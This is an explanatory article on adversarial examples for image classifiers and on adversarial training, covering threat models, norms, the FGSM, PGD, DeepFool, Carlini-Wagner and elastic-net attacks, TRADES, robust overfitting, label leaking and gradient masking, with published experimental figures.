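# Adversarial training and the perturbations it does and does not resist

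## What adversarial perturbations are and how adversarial training answers them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually kept small by some measure, that is chosen to make a machine-learning model err. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is a method of making models withstand these perturbations. An attack alters the training inputs, and the model learns to give the right output anyway. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values, return a score for each label, and predict the label with the highest score.

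Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a change to each one that a person can hardly see. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) made the digits barely readable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

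The changes also caused errors in networks they were not designed for, which an accident of one training run could not explain. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the digits that Szegedy and colleagues had altered to cause errors in a different network, with layers of 200 units. It misclassified none of the digits to which they had added a larger amount of random noise.

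The problem is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) traces it to spam filters, citing Dalvi and co-workers, who modelled spammer and filter as players in a game, and Biggio and co-workers, who later used gradients to construct hostile inputs for several kinds of classifier, including a neural network. People could easily spot Biggio's altered digits, but later attacks on deep networks used changes too small for people to see.

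### Threat models and norms

Judging a claim of robustness requires a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the setting considered here, the attacker acts only after training and can alter inputs but not the model or its training data.

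A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, assume white-box access. They argue this is realistic because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the target. A targeted attack tries to produce one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

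The perturbation set, written S, contains all the changes that the threat model allows. Researchers usually define it by a norm, a measure of the size of a change δ, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed. Three norms recur:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|

Their names are the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. A fourth measure, ℓ0, simply counts the altered entries.

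The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. If every value in the picture changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.031, an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96. If only one value changes, from 0 to 1, all three norms equal 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows the small change to every value but not the large change to one, and an ℓ1 budget of 10 does the reverse. Neither budget's set of allowed changes contains the other's, so robustness within one does not guarantee robustness within the other.

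None of these norms measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and use the norms because earlier work did. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) focus on ℓ∞ and leave richer notions of similarity to later research.

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs that a specified attack has perturbed within a specified budget.

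### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a linear model. Suppose the score for the right label is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and the attacker may move each input by at most ε. A change δ shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves each input by the full ε, against the sign of its weight. Every term then pushes the same way, and the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Lecture notes from MIT give the same derivation.

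Suppose a linear model takes the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture, each weight has size 0.01, and each input can change by up to ε = 8/255. Changing one input moves the score by at most about 0.0003, which is negligible. Changing every input by the full ε, with signs chosen so that all the changes push the score the same way, moves it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total change averages zero with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.017. The change from the chosen signs is about 55 times this standard deviation.

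When the weights are equal in size, that ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and a ratio of about 388. Suppose the small picture starts with a score of 0.5 and the label flips at zero. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can flip the label with a budget just over 4/255. With random signs at 8/255, flipping it would take a shift nearly 29 standard deviations from the average.

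The same reasoning applies to the other norms. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker does best to move along w, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to use the whole budget on the input whose weight is largest in absolute value, as long as pixel values stay in range.

Whether this explains deep networks is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train, and an attack derived from the linear picture worked on many kinds of models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly and showed that networks are not literally linear around an image. It computed the linear pieces that make up a network's function between an image and its adversarial version, and found many of them, with more along the attack's direction than along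 random ones.

Carlini and Wagner had measured a looser form of linearity, in which the raw score of the target class rose almost steadily along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since the score can still rise at a fairly even rate along a path made of many short pieces. The linear model explains why small changes add up but doesn't predict well exactly where the classifier's errors lie, which leaves room for attacks that compute the gradient more than once.

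### Five attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks search for the most damaging change of size at most ε, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that alters the predicted label.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest fixed-budget attack:

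x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the right label, and L for the loss, which is large when the model's output fits the label badly. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each input value to raise the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction. On a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ change. On a deep network it is an approximation, but a fast one because it needs only one gradient. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made an undefended network misclassify 89.4% of the digits.

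Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends the same budget in smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is normally smaller than ε, and the attack computes a fresh gradient at every new point. The operation Π returns the result to the perturbation set, which under an ℓ∞ budget means clipping any value more than ε from the original. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the set and repeat the attack from several such points. FGSM is the special case of one full step from the original image. PGD takes more computation in proportion to its number of steps, but it follows the loss where it curves away from the first gradient.

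DeepFool belongs to the minimum-norm family. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, begin with a linear classifier whose label depends on the sign of f(x). The shortest way to the boundary, in ℓ2 length, is the perpendicular:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the worked example, with a score of 0.5, the step has a length of about 0.90. For a deep network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of f at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. Because the steps can end exactly on the boundary, the method lengthens the final change by 2% to cross it. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary of each rival class and steps towards the nearest.

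DeepFool's changes were a fifth of the size of FGSM's on one MNIST network and about 25 times smaller on GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs. Part of that gap arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε large enough to defeat the model on 90% of the images, which was larger than the easy images needed. DeepFool was slower, taking 110 milliseconds per image on the MNIST network against 20 for FGSM.

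Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Standard optimisers cannot handle the requirement "the label must be t" directly, so the two authors turned it into a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

g(x′) = max( [largest Z(x′)ᵢ among labels other than t] − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of label i, its raw score before the network converts scores to probabilities. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears once t has the highest score. A larger κ requires t to have the highest score by a margin, so the model makes the error with high confidence. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack finds a suitable value by binary search. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimises v, which can take any value.

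This process is slow. To compare penalties, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of search over c, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. Of the seven penalties they tried, the worst gave changes about three times as large as the best. They were testing defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their new attacks succeeded against it on every image.

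The elastic-net attack, from Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, adds an ℓ1 term to the same objective:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Setting β to zero gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. When β is above zero, each gradient step ends with a shrinkage step that resets any pixel value that has moved by β or less and moves every other value back toward its original by β. The remaining change therefore falls on fewer pixels. Chen and colleagues designed the attack because earlier work had almost entirely used ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and they found that its examples transferred well. On MNIST, examples made on an undefended network fooled a distilled one nearly 99% of the time.

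| Attack | Family | Gradient steps | Norm in the form given above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | fixed budget | one | ℓ∞ |
| PGD | fixed budget | several to hundreds | ℓ∞ |
| DeepFool | smallest change | usually few | ℓ2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | smallest change | up to many thousands | ℓ2 |
| Elastic-net | smallest change | many | ℓ1 and ℓ2 together |

Researchers can convert results between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. Cinà and colleagues run a fixed-budget attack at several values of ε and search for the smallest that works. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, so the robust accuracy at any ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. Plotting that share against ε gives a curve that falls from clean accuracy towards zero.

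Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve, because the curves of two models can cross. When they moved ε away from the usual value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. The robust accuracy measured at each ε can be higher than the true figure for the images tested, but never lower, because an attack can miss a small change that would fool the model. An attack's score also depends on the software used to run it. Against one CIFAR-10 model, Cinà and colleagues scored one library's elastic-net attack at 83% of the best result they could assemble from all attacks, and another library's version at 38%.

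### Agents, and the difference between resisting and detecting

The same attacks work on reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that act in an environment step by step and learn from rewards. At each step, the agent receives data about the environment, called an observation, such as a frame of a video game. Its policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. An observation perturbation changes what the agent receives but not the environment's true state. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, recount that two groups showed in 2017 that FGSM changes to observations severely damage an agent's performance.

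A defender can try to resist a perturbation, which means keeping the output correct despite it, or to detect it, which means flagging the input as suspect, whatever the model then does with it. Robust accuracy measures resistance. Detection is measured by the share of perturbed inputs that the detector flags and the share of ordinary inputs that it flags by mistake. A defense can achieve either aim without the other, as when a detector flags an altered picture that the classifier mislabels.

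Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen favour detection because they think complete resistance may be impossible. But Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which ten detection methods missed the Carlini-Wagner attack. Some attacks are also easier to detect than others.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is meant to make a network resist adversarial perturbations, but Szegedy and colleagues, who tried it first, used it to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network and continually replaced part of the pool. The error on clean digits fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% with careful use of dropout, a standard technique for reducing overfitting. The optimiser that produced the examples was too slow for wide use.

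FGSM removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an equal mixture of the loss on clean digits and the loss on FGSM versions of them, recomputing the FGSM versions as the network changed. Error on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained a network with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples. This result supports the arithmetic of the linear model. Random noise hardly ever points in a harmful direction, so training on it does almost nothing, even when the noise is the right size.

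Mądry and colleagues then stated the goal in general form:

minimise over θ the expected value of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expectation is over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to make even this worst loss small. If S contains only the zero change, the objective reduces to ordinary training. In practice, each round attacks a batch of training images and updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the altered images. Formulations like this go back to the statistician Abraham Wald and have a long history in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst case.

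For a linear classifier with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the inner maximum has an exact solution, a case that Goodfellow and colleagues also examined. Ordinary logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The worst change within an ℓ∞ budget takes ε‖w‖₁ off the score in favour of the right label, so the adversarial loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·f(x)))

In the worked example, a correct score of 0.5 has an ordinary loss of 0.47 and an adversarial loss of 0.95. Training can reduce the adversarial loss by raising the correct score or by shrinking the ℓ1 norm of the weights, but it has to balance the two.

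More than a decade after the first experiments, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the most widely used strategy for robustness. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) counts it among the most effective defences but notes that it often reduces clean accuracy. The objective also covers only the perturbations in S. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists robustness to realistic, natural variation as an open question, despite progress on norm-bounded changes.

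The objective comes close to guaranteeing resistance within S, because if the worst loss for an input is small, no allowed change to that input can make the model err. But this worst loss, the inner maximum, is impractical to compute exactly for a deep network. Training instead uses the changes an attack finds, and the true maximum may be higher than the loss they produce. A low training loss may then reflect gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer lead attacks to its errors, although the errors remain. The finished model's resistance therefore depends heavily on the attack used in training.

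## Training against a multi-step attack

Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the training attack. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) calls the resulting method the de facto standard for adversarial training.

### The procedure

Each round of training takes a batch of labelled pictures, often 128, and goes through these steps:

1. Move each picture to a random point in its perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means adding a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
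2. Take K steps of PGD from there, each of size α, with the weights held fixed. After each step, clip the result to the perturbation set and to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed pictures with respect to the weights, and use it for one ordinary training update.

The attack starts from a new random point each time a picture comes up, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several starts per picture within one round of training.

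K steps of size α can move a pixel value by at most Kα. Crossing the full range from −8/255 to +8/255 takes 16/255, so ten steps of 2/255 are enough and seven fall slightly short. Each update requires K + 1 gradient computations instead of one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of ways to make pretrained image models robust, reports that ten steps increase computation about tenfold.

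### Why the update ignores how the attack would change

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, although a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. Write φ(θ) for the inner maximum, the worst loss on one picture. If a single perturbation δ* attains it and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then

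∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Because δ* already maximizes the loss, the small shift in δ* caused by a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the loss. For the linear classifier, the adversarial loss depends on y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁, whose gradient with respect to w is yx − ε·sign(w). Holding the perturbation fixed at δ* = −yε·sign(w) and differentiating y·f(x + δ*) gives y(x + δ*), which is the same gradient.

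Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because many of their units have a kink at zero and PGD finds local maxima rather than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that training rarely lands exactly on a kink, and that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so the update still makes progress against that set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply and relies on the method's record in practice. But according to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a perturbation short of the maximum may give a useless update direction, or a zero gradient that stops training.

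Even when an attack finds a worst-case perturbation exactly, updating the weights to lower the loss on that perturbation can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from Danskin's theorem. The problem can arise when several perturbations tie for worst. Suppose a model has two weights, both at zero, and two tied perturbations produce losses of θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, plus the same constant. A gradient descent step on the first loss moves the weights to (−η, −2η), where η is the learning rate. The first loss falls by 5η, but the second rises by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises however small η is. Lowering θ₁ alone would have reduced both losses.

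Latorre and colleagues proposed a rule for finding a direction that lowers the worst loss when several perturbations tie for it. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training early on. But PGD training did better on networks with the usual ReLU units and batch normalisation (layers that rescale their inputs using statistics of the batch), and they say current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiments.

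### The 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues first examined the inner search by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, but acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher losses that PGD does not find.

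Training on MNIST used a 40-step attack with a step size of 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. Without adversarial training, the network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits and 6.4% of FGSM examples. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% against a 40-step PGD attack. A stronger attack, with 100 steps and 20 random starts, reduced that to 89.3%, so the number of starts mattered somewhat.

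The CIFAR-10 experiments used a training attack with seven steps of 2/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
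| Standard | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

Training with a weak inner search can leave a network vulnerable to stronger attacks. The wide network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean pictures, but it got nothing right under PGD. Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training.

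The comparison also shows the value of capacity, meaning the range of functions a network can represent. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13 points in the standard network and 8 in the wide one. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a robust decision boundary has to pass around a whole box of perturbed pictures rather than a single point, so it needs a more complicated shape. Some small networks gave every input the same label after PGD training, although ordinary training made them accurate.

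MNIST was much easier, apparently because the network could learn to threshold brightness. The first layer of the robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and all three applied thresholds that remove small changes to dark pixels. Thresholding loses little information in handwritten digits because most of their pixels are close to black or white, but this isn't true of colour photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test digit.

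### How training flattens the loss

PGD training makes a network harder to attack, but it also simplifies the attacker's problem by making the loss less curved. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an existing CIFAR-10 network for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data) on DeepFool examples. They then measured the curvature of the loss around 100 test pictures, using the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. An eigenvalue near zero means the loss is nearly linear in that direction. The extra training greatly reduced the large eigenvalues.

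A one-dimensional version of their analysis shows why this helps. Suppose the loss rises by gr + ½νr² when the input moves a distance r, where g is the slope and ν the curvature, and the label changes once the loss has risen by c. The distance to an error is then

r = (g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, the distance to the error is 1 when the curvature is zero, 0.5 when it is 4, and 0.33 when it is 12. At a fixed curvature, a steeper loss also brings the error closer. The finding is therefore compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the slope causes the damage in a linear model and curvature adds to it in a nonlinear one.

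Flattening the loss also narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. At a budget of 4/255, the original network correctly classified 38.0% of FGSM examples but only 0.2% of 20-step PGD examples. After the extra training, it classified 61.0% and 56.9% correctly. A single gradient step now finds most of the harmful perturbations because the gradient changes little across the perturbation set. This should also help training, since a short attack gets closer to the worst perturbation when the loss is nearly linear.

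Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether flattening causes the robustness or merely accompanies it by training networks without adversarial examples and penalising curvature directly. The penalty grows with the difference between the gradients at a picture and at a nearby point. Against 20-step PGD at 8/255, a standard-sized network trained this way reached 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for PGD training and 0.0% for ordinary training. Reducing curvature therefore produced most of the gain on this network.

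### TRADES and its weight

PGD training in its original form uses only perturbed pictures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed TRADES, a method that puts clean pictures back into the loss. They start by splitting robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to cross it. The TRADES loss has a term for each, and its usual form is

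minimise over θ the expected value of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the labels, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. The KL term penalizes only changes in the output under perturbation and doesn't use the correct label, so unlabeled pictures can contribute to it. The attack has to start slightly away from the original picture because the KL term and its gradient are both zero there.

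Zhang and colleagues use a toy problem to show how β trades accuracy for robustness. Points lie on a line, and their label switches every ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point across a boundary. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without perturbations. A very small β leads to the accurate classifier and a very large β to the constant one.

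On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0% and lifted accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it to 5 cut clean accuracy to 81.7% and lifted robust accuracy to 50.6%, a gain of about one point for each point of clean accuracy lost. MNIST showed hardly any trade-off, probably because the task is easier.

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, using β = 6 and a large network, compared with 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Much of this gain turned out to come from when training stopped, although it had first appeared to come from a better loss function.

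### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust error, the share of perturbed test pictures that the model gets wrong. After the schedule cut the learning rate at epoch 100, robust error fell to 43.2%, but it soon began to climb and ended at 51.4%. The loss on perturbed training pictures kept falling throughout, so the training curve alone would not reveal the problem. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

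Prolonged training raised robust error on several datasets. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it rose from a best value of 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Wider networks had lower robust error but still got worse with prolonged training. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but their best results were worse than those from a single sharp cut in the learning rate.

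TRADES also overfitted in a rerun, where its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Its published figure of 43.4% came from a model saved shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% by stopping ordinary PGD training at its best point, using the same type of network and the same attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that TRADES scores can also overstate robustness.

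The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the saved model (checkpoint) that performs best on data held out from training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training pictures and got a robust test error of 46.9% on a smaller network, close to the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in the run. Methods that prevent overfitting in ordinary training did less well when training ran to the end. Robust test error was 48.8% with part of each picture blanked out, 49.1% with pairs of pictures blended, and 53.0% with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Only extra unlabelled pictures combined with early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone.

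Weight averaging is nearly as cheap. Alongside the weights θ, the program keeps a running average and uses it as the final model:

θ_avg ← τ·θ_avg + (1 − τ)·θ

With τ = 0.9995, the average reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao trained networks with and without averaging and tested them with AutoAttack, the standard test, which is a fixed set of four attacks. Averaging raised robust accuracy from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it also added about 1% to the training time and lowered clean accuracy from 85.4% to 82.4%.

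Both versions kept their best checkpoint, so the gain was in addition to any from early stopping. Pan and Yao used a smooth learning-rate schedule, and the gain may be smaller with other training recipes, since their network without averaging reached 48.4% accuracy against ten-step PGD, while a similarly sized early-stopped network from Rice and colleagues reached about 53%.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists further remedies, including softened labels and training with adversarial changes to the weights. It also distinguishes robust overfitting, a gradual decline under multi-step training, from the abrupt collapse that can occur in single-step training.

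### Choices in current recipes

Training recipes for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 now use much the same attack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) and *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) both use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Recipes use fewer steps for models that need more compute. *Adaptive Causal Alignment* uses two steps on ImageNet, and *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) uses two for a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text.

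If the training attack is too weak, the model will be less accurate against a longer attack than against the one it was trained on. The longer attack must have enough steps to reveal this gap. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) follows a single-step training run through a collapse, during which accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the model.

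The right budget depends on the task and on where training starts. Budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are both common, and many practitioners now start from a pretrained model that has no robustness. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) show that training from such a model can stall at first. At 4/255, validation accuracy stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on everyday objects and epoch 25 on car models, and past epoch 30 on aircraft types. Longer delays went with worse final models. Clean accuracy that stays near chance therefore suggests that the budget is too large, at least for that stage of training.

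Their remedy is to start with a budget of zero and raise it steadily to the target. For one pretrained network on the aircraft pictures, this increased clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. On dog breeds, the same network gained 11 points of clean accuracy but lost nearly 3 points of robust accuracy. A budget that is too small is harder to notice, because the model does well until someone tests it with larger perturbations. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted perturbations up to its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy fell sharply when they were slightly larger.

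*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared the TRADES loss with the original PGD loss on 40 pretrained models and found TRADES better overall, most clearly on large models. *Robust Alignment* keeps the original TRADES weight of 6 in its comparisons. High clean accuracy with poor robust accuracy suggests that the weight is too low. If raising the weight keeps lowering clean accuracy but barely changes robust accuracy, it is too high. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, increasing the weight from 4 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.4.

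Pan and Yao choose a checkpoint by holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and keeping the model with the highest accuracy on them under ten-step PGD. If the last checkpoint scores well below the best one, the model has overfitted. Choosing by clean accuracy can hide this. In the run that Pan followed, it rose from 73% to 80% over the same 100 updates in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

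## Training against a single-step attack and how it fails

Ten-step PGD training needs eleven gradient computations per batch, and FGSM training needs two. The difference in training time is smaller but still large. When Pan and Yao trained the same network for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 with each method, FGSM took 33 minutes and PGD with weight averaging took 117. On Tiny-ImageNet, the times were 2.3 and 7.9 hours.

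A single step finds the worst perturbation only while the loss is nearly linear around the picture. Training can lower the loss on FGSM examples by making the network robust, but it can also do so by making the loss so nonlinear that FGSM misses the worst perturbation. This evidently happened to the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which resisted FGSM but not PGD.

### Label leaking

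An early sign of the problem was a network that classified attacked pictures more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, replacing half the pictures in each batch with altered versions. When they trained on FGSM examples, the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean pictures and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM pictures, depending on the perturbation budget.

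Kurakin and colleagues argued that FGSM reveals the true label to the network. The attack computes the gradient of the loss for that label, so the pattern of pluses and minuses it adds to the picture depends on the label. After only one step the pattern is simple and predictable, and a network can learn to recognise it. They called this label leaking, and they count a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies a picture altered using the true label but misclassifies the same picture altered without using it. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000, which is probably why nobody had noticed.

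Their remedy was to aim the step at the label that the network considers least likely, y_LL:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The leak disappeared with this attack, which never uses the true label. The retrained network classified about 74% of the altered pictures correctly at every budget tested, compared with about 30% for an ordinary network. But against a multi-step version of the same attack, with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, the retrained network's accuracy was 1.5% and the ordinary network's was 0.7%.

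Removing the true label from the attack therefore did not solve the main problem, and it may not reliably stop label leaking either. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to true labels. It suggests a different cause: at small perturbation budgets, the correlation between gradients turned slightly negative, so a step meant to raise the loss lowered it.

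### Misleading gradients and ensemble adversarial training

Kurakin and colleagues had found that multi-step perturbations transfer poorly from one network to another, and concluded that their network, which resisted single-step perturbations, should be safe from black-box attackers. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that single-step perturbations transferred from another network could still fool it. With a budget of 16/256, single-step perturbations caused an error rate of 36.3% when computed on a different, undefended network, compared with 26.6% when computed from the network's own gradients.

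A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack should not come out weaker. That it did is a symptom of gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced it to the training objective, which is to minimise

L(θ, x_FGSM, y)

instead of the worst loss in the perturbation set. A flexible network can make this quantity small in two very different ways. It can make every allowed change harmless, or it can arrange its gradients so that FGSM lands on a harmless change while harmful ones remain elsewhere. The objective does not distinguish between them.

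The measurements suggested that misleading gradients were the cause. On an ordinary network, a single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. On the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient had not vanished, since its average size had increased. The single-step examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weak, fooling other, undefended networks less often than examples made on an ordinary network did.

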